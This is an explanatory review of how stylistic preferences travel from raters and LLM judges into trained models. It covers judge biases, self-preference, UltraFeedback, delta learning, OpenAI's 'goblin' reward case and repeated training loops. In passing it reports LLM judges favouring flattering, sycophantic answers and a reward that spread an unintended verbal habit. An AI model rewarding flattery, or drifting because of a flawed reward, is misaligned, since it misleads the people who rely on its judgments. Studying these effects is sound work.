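Few studies, if any, trace a measured human preference through to a student model. In theory, though, the preference can carry over. In the earlier worked example, raters' slight preference for chatbot vocabulary raised the share of an ideal policy's answers containing it from 10% to 43%. A student that copied that policy perfectly would use it just as often.

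However, the evidence for each step comes from different traits and models. Juzek and Ward tested how people respond to word choice. Zhang and colleagues traced a bias toward lists and bold text from a reward model into a policy, but they had introduced that bias with pairs they constructed. Sun and colleagues showed that students take on a recognizable style, but didn't examine where the teachers' style came from. Students also may not take on every trait of their teachers, since LLaMa2-7B's answers became much longer after it learned from a model that wrote shorter ones.

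A direct test would start with two copies of one fine-tuned model. One would train on human comparisons as the raters left them, and the other on the same comparisons rebalanced so that a chosen trait no longer predicted which answer won. Both would then answer the same new prompts, and each set of answers would train a student from an unrelated base model. Any consistent difference in the trait between the students would come from the raters. Outsiders can't run this test on commercial chatbots because the makers keep their comparisons private, but open models and public human ratings such as HelpSteer would be enough.

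## When models replace human raters

Many preference datasets contain no human judgments. Models write the candidate answers, an LLM judge picks the winner, and a developer trains another model on the result. The judge can introduce a stylistic bias, since it may favour a trait such as length or text that resembles its own. The models that write the answers can also introduce one. If the stronger model uses more lists, answers with lists will usually win even when the judge considers only content.

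### Who wrote and who judged UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback, the dataset from which Zhang and colleagues removed lists and bold text, is a popular example. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it from 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 (GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and 14 open models) and had each write an answer. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score means. Averaging the four scores gives one number per answer, and any two answers with different averages can form a preference pair.

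GPT-4 was one of 17 models that could supply answers, and four of them answered each prompt, so GPT-4 graded its own work on roughly 24% of prompts. Some of the other models, including Vicuna and Alpaca, were trained on output from OpenAI's models. When GPT-4's answer beat one from Falcon, an open model, the label could reflect better content, a trait that GPT-4 favours in anyone's writing, or a preference for its own way of writing, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

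The labels capture much of what people like. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted the human choice in an average of 66.8% of pairs across four human preference datasets.

### A judge's taste for style

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked LLM judges to compare chatbots' answers with a baseline answer. The judges gave verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict, without being told how to weigh the criteria. Across the chatbots, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness, averaged over four judges.

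This doesn't necessarily mean that style decided the verdicts. Each judge produced all its scores together, so its style score may only reflect its overall score, much as crowdworkers' accuracy ratings in Hosking and colleagues' study seemed to follow their general impression.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Feuer and colleagues took one chatbot's answers, changed all of them in the same way, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

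| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge penalized brevity almost five times as heavily as a false fact, even though the instructions for shortening the answers said to keep every factual claim. The sarcasm result is less informative, because the rewrites were meant to be obnoxious and most users would dislike them too. No people rated the same changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the judge's preferences differ from people's.

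*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which starts from pairs of answers that people had already judged. For traits such as length and confident wording, a Gemini model rewrote the chosen answer to remove the trait and the rejected answer to add it. A stronger Gemini model then judged the new pair, and the researchers discarded the pair if this verdict didn't match the human one. The full benchmark, which also tests for the effects of things such as answer order, has 4,504 pairs covering 12 biases.

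The main measure takes the pairs that a judge got right before the change and gives the percentage that it got wrong afterwards. These are the results for six of the 18 judges:

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 45.4% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
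| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 13.7% |

Prometheus, a small model fine-tuned for judging, did worse than general-purpose models that were only prompted. The last row shows a reward model. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs predicted robustness poorly. Another reward model of the same size matched Skywork's 83% accuracy but changed from right to wrong twice as often.

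These percentages overstate the bias of the better judges, because a verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the trait. Over all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only two percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by more than 21 points. The filter lowers the measured bias, because it removes any pair in which the added trait misled the stronger Gemini model.

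### A taste for familiar text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), an early study of self-preference, found that models' preference for their own news summaries was linked to their ability to recognize them. But a model often choosing its own answers is weak evidence of bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model that writes better answers should choose them more often.

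Looking only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse doesn't fully isolate self-preference. A model that can't answer a question may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and will sometimes vote for its own mistake by chance. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge voted for it than for its own.

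On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance, 22.9 points more than it gave the substitutes. GPT-4 gave its own inferior news summaries a lower chance than it gave the substitutes. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured.

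A smaller preference also extends to a model's relatives. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge answers from all four, though never their own. Comparing how much a judge supports each family would mainly show which family writes best. The researchers instead kept the answers fixed and compared judges. Each family's answers did better with the judge from the same family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. (*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison for medical answers.)

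Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, a judge assigned tokens in its own family's text about twice the probability it assigned tokens in other families' text. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, whereas controlling for human quality ratings didn't reduce it. This would closely parallel the typicality bias described earlier, in which people supposedly favour predictable text, except that what counts as predictable differs from judge to judge.

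*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models judge students, which are models trained on their own outputs or those of a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a base model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another. If GPT-4o's student won 60% of the time when GPT-4o judged and 40% when Gemini did, the leakage score would be 20%, because 60% is a fifth higher than the 50% average.

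With students built on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. In a test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when a different model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style. It fell to 9.8% when the format was neutralized instead.

The leakage score can't separate a judge's preference for familiar text from its preference for a trait such as lists. If Gemini favours lists more than GPT-4o does, and Gemini's student writes more of them, Gemini will tend to rate that student higher than GPT-4o does, which raises the score even if familiarity plays no part. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama may mean only that their preferences are similar.

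The study also tested student models that learned from a judge's labels rather than its writing. These students first trained on human-written examples, then learned through DPO from GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between existing answers. Their leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students fine-tuned on the judges' own answers. A model therefore seems to pass on much less of its style when it only labels training data than when it writes the data.

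### Learning from the difference between two writers

A developer can also skip the judge and assume that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller model's. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on such pairs can improve a model even if both answers are worse than its own, because the model learns from the difference between them.

They prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Represent the ideal model and the two writers as arrows of length 1, where an arrow closer to the ideal means a more accurate model. Let θ* be the ideal, θ₁ the stronger writer and θ₂ the weaker one. Making the first writer's answers more likely and the second's less likely moves the student roughly along θ₁ − θ₂, and the part of that movement toward the ideal is

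(θ₁ − θ₂) · θ* = cos(θ₁, θ*) − cos(θ₂, θ*)

This is positive whenever the first writer is more accurate, even if both are inaccurate. But θ₁ − θ₂ also includes every other difference between the writers. The proof works because those differences rarely reinforce the student's existing errors when there are many dimensions.

Geng and colleagues paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from the 1.5B version, always marked the larger model's answer as chosen, and ran DPO on the SFT version of the open model Tülu 3. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used answers from stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. One of the benchmarks uses an LLM judge, but without it both gains are still about 4.3 points. When GPT-4o judged the Qwen pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time.

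Another of their experiments shows that the same mechanism can strongly affect style. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a new heading. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1. A student trained with DPO can therefore show far more of a trait than either answer in its training pairs.

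### Two fixed writers

In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), examined what a model learns when the same two writers produce every pair. Suppose the larger model uses some trait in a share p₁ of its answers and the smaller in a share p₂. Anyone who looks only for that trait, and guesses when both answers or neither has it, will identify the winner with accuracy

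½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

If the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its answers and the smaller in 40%, choosing by bold text alone picks the winner 75% of the time. More data from the same two models won't change this. With a varied pool of writers, the winning answer has the bold text in some pairs and the losing answer has it in others, so only the average difference remains.

The researchers took the prompts from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and generated new answers with pairs of larger and smaller models. The larger model's answer was treated as the chosen one, and it was often longer. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs in the original data. In two pairs of OLMo models, the larger model's answer was longer less than half the time, but formatting could still distinguish the two models' answers.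 A simple classifier using 11 formatting features of answers to maths problems separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another.

This table gives the average change on seven benchmarks after DPO, in percentage points:

| Trained model | Original data: many writers and a judge | Two fixed writers, average of five pairs | Nine writers, no judge |
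|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Models trained on answers from two fixed writers learned to rank the winning answers above the losing ones much more reliably than models trained on the original data, but they improved less on the benchmarks. One would expect this if they had learned an easy cue.

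In the test where nine models wrote the answers, Curci and colleagues sorted those models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always marked the higher tier's answer as chosen. This helped three of the four trained models. The improvement may have been limited because only the middle tier's answers appeared as both chosen and rejected. Answers from the top three models were always chosen and those from the bottom three were always rejected, so any habit the top three shared still predicted which answer was chosen.

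The study doesn't prove that style caused the poor results. The original data used a judge as well as more writers, and the researchers didn't remove the stylistic differences from the pairs to see whether the scores recovered. They measured benchmark scores rather than the style of the trained models' answers. It is also unclear why Geng and colleagues could match the results of judge-labelled data using two writers when this study could not, even with OLMo 2 1B itself.

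UltraFeedback takes its answers from a large pool of models, which should weaken the link between style and quality. Cui and colleagues included several sizes of the same model so that similar styles would appear in both good and bad answers. But if stronger models generally write longer answers, length will still predict which answer is preferred, however many models are in the pool.

### Inherited from people or added by the judge

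LLM judges probably get some of their stylistic biases from human ratings. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers penalized short answers more than false ones, as did Feuer and colleagues' LLM judge, and voters on Chatbot Arena favour longer answers.

LLM judges also show preferences that people share weakly or not at all. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges chose Markdown over plain prose 73–97% of the time. People chose it 57% of the time, though that figure comes from two annotators and 30 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM evaluators chose flattering answers 75–85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), adding surface markers, such as cues of authority or popularity, to otherwise identical answers lowered judges' scores by 0.57 to 1.56 points but hardly changed people's quality ratings.

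*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that some differences between LLM judges and human raters may reflect human biases, and recommends correcting judges toward human preferences only if the goal is agreement with people. A developer who wants accurate answers shouldn't adjust a judge to miss the errors that crowdworkers missed in Hosking and colleagues' study.

### Whether explicit criteria help

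UltraFeedback's separate criteria may have helped reward models predict human choices slightly better. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged criterion scores and another on a single overall score from GPT-4, adding the same human preference data to both. The first predicted human choices 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. However, GPT-4 read four answers together for the criterion scores and one at a time for the overall score, which could also explain the difference.

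Model judges remain biased in some ways even when given more detailed criteria. On HealthBench, which scores medical answers against long lists of specific criteria, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong self-preference. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that six judges favoured certain positions in the list of score options. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes safety verdicts that changed when the criteria were slightly reworded. It also reports that detailed criteria help with reasoning tasks but can hurt with code when some of the criteria are irrelevant.

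Criteria work better when they give the judge something definite to check. A judge deciding whether an answer is helpful has far more room to favor lists than one checking whether it has the three paragraphs a user asked for. In the HealthBench study, self-preference was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which yes-or-no checklists increased agreement.

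### The case for model judges

Model judges cost much less than human raters. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for 271,000 Tülu 3 prompts cost about $10,000. One human comparison per prompt would cost about $135,000, assuming the two minutes per comparison that Wu and Aji's experts took and the $15 an hour that Juzek and Ward paid. Model labels can also be about as good as an ordinary rater's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research showing that GPT-4 agrees with people roughly as often as people agree with one another.

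A model judge also doesn't get tired, and it receives the same instructions for every pair. It can still be inconsistent in other ways. In Awuni and colleagues' study, reversing the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. But a developer can run every comparison in both orders and record a tie when the winner changes. This doubles the cost of judging, which is small to begin with.

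The strongest argument for model judges may be that developers can test and correct them. If a judge seems to favour lists, a developer can test it on counterfactual pairs, change its instructions and relabel the whole dataset. With human raters, the developer would have to pay people to rate the dataset again.

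## What happens over several model generations

Companies train new models partly on text from older ones. A habit that a reward encourages in one model can therefore appear in the next model's training data, and another round of preference training can strengthen it. OpenAI has described one such case, involving goblins, in detail.

### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company checked the model for verbal tics, and that a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words. Since the release, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the words in metaphors, which seemed harmless.

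Goblins appeared much more often in GPT-5.4's responses. This time OpenAI noticed that they were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

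The instructions could explain some of the mentions of goblins, but not why newer models produced more of them. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

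That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. The ideal policy described earlier treats every prompt separately, so it would have used creature words such as "goblin" more often only under those instructions. But during training, creature words became more frequent by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. A neural network uses the same weights in both settings, so a habit it learns in one can appear in the other.

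OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Rewarding playfulness during reinforcement learning makes a model mention goblins more often in its answers. The company reuses some of these answers as SFT examples, and a model trained on them learns to mention goblins even where it isn't rewarded for doing so. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were justified.

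OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex forbidding talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. ChatGPT itself still mentioned goblins at times. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) quotes several examples, including "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin," from one long conversation about a presentation.

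The case is good evidence that a reward can spread a verbal habit far beyond the setting the reward was meant for. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because OpenAI doesn't say that the Nerdy reward came from human ratings. A language model grading answers against a description of the personality could have produced the same preference.

The evidence for the last part of the loop, the reuse of old answers, is circumstantial. GPT-5.5's SFT data contained creature words, but OpenAI doesn't report how much more common they were than in ordinary text. GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the faulty reward, since its training began before the discovery. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data in the same clean-up, so a later drop in mentions of goblins can't show which change mattered. Training one model with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered would separate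 the effects of the two changes.

The LessWrong post *Goblin mode 24 hours later* reports an outside test that found few goblins. The test ran several short prompts ten times each on five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. When asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers. Asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. The post takes these results as evidence against the goblin habit originating in preference training. But the prompts invite literal goblins or one-word answers, while OpenAI described a habit of using goblins in metaphors.

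### A simple model of repeated training

This calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate when a loop like this would matter. Suppose a stylistic trait appears in 1% of human text. Each generation's base model trains on a mixture in which a share s comes from the previous generation's model and the rest from people, and it reproduces the trait at exactly the mixture's rate. Preference training then triples the trait's odds. Under the formula derived earlier, this happens when raters choose the trait 52.4% of the time and β is about 11.

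If the previous model shows the trait at rate q, the new base model shows it at rate

p = (1 − s) × 0.01 + s × q

and preference training raises that to 3p/(1 + 2p). The first generation has only human text to learn from, so its odds go from 1 in 99 to 3 in 99, which is a rate of 2.9%. After that, the result depends on s:

| Generation | s = 0 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
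| 2 | 2.9% | 4.1% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 4.7% | 9.4% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 5.0% | 14.1% | 45.0% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 5.2% | 19.7% | 71.1% |
| Long run | 2.9% | 5.5% | 52% | 100% |

Raters' preferences are the same in every column and every generation. When s is 0.2, reusing old output nearly doubles the effect of preference training, after which the effect stops growing. When s is 0.5, the trait eventually appears in about half of all answers.

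The difference depends on whether s is above or below one third. While a trait is rare, its odds and its probability are almost equal, so tripling the odds roughly triples the probability. Mixing in human text multiplies the previous model's contribution by s, and preference training multiplies it by 3. A hundred answers with the trait in one generation therefore lead to about 300 × s in the next, on top of those that come from human text. If s is above one third, that is more than a hundred, and the trait keeps growing until it is no longer rare. If s is below one third, each generation's contribution shrinks toward zero over later generations. In general, a rare trait keeps spreading until it is common when s times the odds multiplier is greater than 1, much as a disease spreads when each patient infects more than one other person.

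The threshold is easiest to see with a very rare trait, such as one that appears in one in 10,000 human texts. With s at 0.2, the trait settles at 0.06%, which is too rare for anyone to notice. With s at 0.5, it eventually reaches about 50%, but takes 15 generations to pass 10%. Stronger optimization pressure lowers the threshold. At β = 20, the same 52.4% preference multiplies the odds by 6.8, so an s of 0.15 is enough to cross it.

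In the long run with s at 0.5, the base model would show the trait in 26% of its text before any preference training. Someone who compared that base model with the finished chatbot might conclude that the trait came from pretraining text. That would be true of this generation, but the text would have the trait because of ratings given to earlier models. This is one reason why comparing checkpoints of a recent model can't show where its style originally came from.

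Removing the reward wouldn't eliminate the trait immediately either. If preference training stopped favouring the trait after it had reached 52%, and s stayed at 0.5, it would appear in the next four generations at rates of 26%, 14%, 7% and 4%. That may be why OpenAI filtered its training data as well as removing the reward for goblins.

Some differences between real training and the illustration help the trait spread, and others hinder it. If people prefer to publish answers with the trait, their choices add a second multiplier. If publication raised the odds by half and preference training then tripled them, the threshold would fall from 33% to 22%. But the web also contains text from models without the trait, which dilutes the trait just as human text does. Developers also change their rewards between generations, whereas the illustration applies the same reward in every generation.

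### How much text comes from models

The share of AI text on the web gives one rough indication of s. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram, a model that detects AI writing, on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%.

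The 35% figure covers an unusual part of the web, the 10% to 15% of pages that state a date in their code. Pew Research Center points out that *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* found the same percentage for new websites using different data. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, so it wrongly flags some human-written pages, but too few to explain the later rise. It agreed with its maker's more accurate commercial detector on 96% of pages. In 2026, about 9% of pages on .com addresses showed signs of AI text, compared with about 1% on .edu and .gov addresses.

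Bestvater and colleagues also counted some habits associated with chatbots, on pages published after ChatGPT's release. These are the rates per 10,000 words:

| Habit | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| 27 words typical of AI | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Pew's headline comparisons start from early 2023, when few pages could have a date after ChatGPT's release, so the first column probably uses a small sample. Since late 2023, the typical words have become only about a fifth more common, and the list includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant". Em dashes have become more than twice as common over the same period, mostly since 2025. Graphite's counts showed that some developers were already reducing them by then, so em dashes can remain common on the web even after the newest models have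 stopped overusing them.

In the illustration, a share of 10% would raise the trait from 2.9% to only 3.7% in the long run. A share of 35%, just above the threshold, would raise it to about 20%. Neither share is really s, because a page lightly edited with a chatbot counts as much as one a chatbot wrote in full, and because developers filter the web before training on it and keep using older text. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, reviewed the published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that developers usually reuse earlier datasets and add newer web pages.

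The share of model-written text is far higher in later training, where model-written answers often make up the whole dataset. Whether a developer's pipeline exceeds the threshold probably depends more on this deliberate reuse than on model-written text from the web, but companies don't publish the figures.

### Why human text changes the result

Training each model on the previous one's output was known to cause model collapse, a gradual loss of variety in the text, before the spread of stylistic quirks became a concern. Rare features of the text disappear first. If a phrase appears in one in 1,000 answers and the next model trains on 1,000 of them, there is a 37% chance that the phrase isn't in the sample. In that case, neither the next model nor any later one learns the phrase unless human text in the training data supplies it again.

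Keeping the original data also limits how far errors can accumulate. Take a very simple model that learns a single number, such as an average, from equal-sized batches of data. If every generation trains only on a new batch from its predecessor, each one adds its own sampling error, and after ten generations the expected squared error is ten times that of the first. If the developer keeps all the old batches, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so it adds only a hundredth as much squared error as the first. The total is then

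1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times the first generation's error. Vu and colleagues cite work arguing that this limit holds for models in general.

The limit applies to random errors, which partly cancel, whereas a stylistic preference shifts the model in the same direction every time. If each new batch differs from the model that wrote it by the same amount, the shifts add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit. The total grows slowly, reaching about 2.9 times the first shift after ten generations and 5.2 times after a hundred. Keeping old data is enough to stop random drift in this simple case, but stopping a steady shift requires new human text in every generation.

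Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove something similar for a loop with selection. In their setup, users pick one output from several, and the next model trains on a mixture of these picks and a fixed set of real data. When users choose from many outputs and their tastes stay the same, the loop follows the same equation as the base model in the illustration above. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) had already shown that repeatedly training on such picks maximizes the users' expected reward. Wei and colleagues also let the users' tastes drift toward whatever the model produces.

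Without real data, this loop can end with the model producing a single output and users preferring that output. Which output it is depends on where the process started. With enough real data in every round, the loop has the same outcome wherever it starts.

Both results are proved only under narrow conditions. The proof that a leading output takes over applies only when that output already makes up more than three quarters of what the model produces. The result for mixed data relies on a cautious bound on how much one round of selection can magnify a difference between two models. Even if users choose almost at random, that bound guarantees a single outcome only when less than a sixth of the training data is synthetic. Larger synthetic shares may well lead to a single outcome too, but the proof doesn't cover them.

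Text from other companies' models is a partial substitute for human text. Vu and colleagues find that models trained on one another's output can pick up knowledge missing from their own data but also risk becoming more alike. For style, that would mean fewer habits peculiar to one company's models and more habits shared by all chatbots.

### Copying without a preference

If training only copied text, the odds multiplier in the illustration would be 1, so the threshold condition could never hold and a trait would stay at the same level or fade. Results from experiments that repeat fine-tuning without a preference step are mostly consistent with this.

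In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small base models on tweets, Reddit posts or Wikipedia paragraphs. Each model generated new texts, which were added to a pool along with new human texts, and a new base model was then fine-tuned on a sample from the pool. The researchers repeated this for 20 generations and varied how much of the added text was synthetic. On one collection of tweets, quality and variety barely fell when the synthetic share was one sixteenth. They fell more at an eighth and more again at a quarter, but raising the share beyond a half did not reduce them further.

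The same share of synthetic data damaged some datasets more than others. To find out why, Kovač and colleagues split four of their datasets into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran the whole process on each cluster with two different synthetic shares. Human text with a more varied vocabulary tended to deteriorate more. Text that covered more varied subjects, or that an LLM judge had scored higher for quality, tended to deteriorate less. These are correlations between clusters, so they don't show that changing a dataset's vocabulary would change how much it deteriorates.

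The effects also mostly stayed within one kind of text. When the models trained on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together, only 3 of the 21 significant effects crossed from one source to another. A stylistic habit that becomes common on Reddit might therefore have little influence on how a model writes an encyclopedia entry, although the experiment measured quality and variety, not particular habits.

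Political slant was the closest thing to a trait in this study. In chains that began with tweets by US senators, strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing collections both led to more neutral text over time. A moderately left-wing collection moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one ended up left-leaning. So repetition can shift a trait without a reward, and the direction depends on the starting text.

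Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested seven traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. ("Idempotent" means that repeating something changes nothing.) One trait, which they call bliss, is a mystical, gushing tone, so it is largely stylistic. They fine-tuned a model to show a trait, had it answer questions about everyday dilemmas, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. They then repeated the process with each new model. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant, in some runs for 20 cycles. With less data, traits usually faded.

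Traits occasionally grew, but the growth rarely lasted. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that started with 24 examples, but collapsed almost to zero with 26. Repeating the successful run ten times with different random seeds never reproduced the growth. The writing also deteriorated when traits grew, and the most optimistic model eventually produced little except lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues saw growth in only 12 of 270 trials when they trained base models on free-form documents, a setup closer to how chatbot text on the web would enter pretraining.

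A trait can survive many generations even when the training data doesn't visibly contain it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues extended the owl experiment described earlier to ten generations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then passed the preference on through filtered number sequences, with each student generating the numbers used to train the next.

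The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal, while the untrained model mentioned them in none of 300 answers. Over three chains, the rate fell from 100% to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% after ten. Most of the loss came at the first step, where the training data changed from text about owls to bare numbers. After that, each generation's rate was about 86% of the previous one's at first and about 93% later. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would eventually vanish or level off.

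These chains were favourable cases. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because nearly all of their output passed the filter. Among eight models whose training differed only in the random seed, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A chain that began with very little usable output lost the preference.

A habit can also persist without showing in a model's output. The tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed the default system prompt, which had been present throughout training. Their internal activations still leaned in the direction associated with owls on every question. When the researchers added the shift in activations from one of these models to the original model, the original model mentioned owls even without the system prompt. A developer who tests a model under one set of instructions could therefore miss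 a trait that appears under another.

Visible habits such as lists should survive at least as well. But even a loss of 14% per generation would matter little compared with the effect of a reward. In the illustration, that loss would raise the threshold for s from 33% to 39%.

### Repeated copying with a preference

The result changes when each generation also goes through preference training. In another set of experiments, Roe and colleagues used DPO with the latest model's answers as chosen and the original model's as rejected. Superstitious optimism and bliss reliably grew when each cycle continued from the latest model, and became extreme in some runs. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle started again from the original model.

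An LLM judge also rated the writing as far more coherent than in the rare cases of growth under SFT. But sentences became very short, and the blissful model began using phrases such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." This is the "not X but Y" construction discussed earlier, although the experiment did not reward it.

In this experiment, the newest model's answer always counted as the preferred one, and no person or reward model chose between answers. Roe and colleagues intended this rule to represent users who keep preferring recent models. The experiment shows that repeated DPO can greatly amplify a trait if the preference never changes. It included no fresh human text, and it didn't test whether real raters would keep choosing "You're the shore" after seeing it ten times.

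In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) built a loop with two filters. A developer selects texts for training, the model writes new ones, and the public selects which of those to keep for the next round. Both selections follow the Bradley-Terry model. In a test with GPT-2 that started from 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, both filters favoured texts of exactly four words, and the average length settled at four words within ten rounds.

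Selecting four-word texts predictably produces four-word texts, but the experiment also shows that human data gives little protection if it has to pass through the same filter. The developer's selection applies to the Wikipedia sentences too, so the long ones rarely reach the model. The illustration assumed that human text enters training unselected, so a developer who scores web pages or human-written answers with a biased reward model and keeps the highest-scoring ones would lose some of the protection human text gives.

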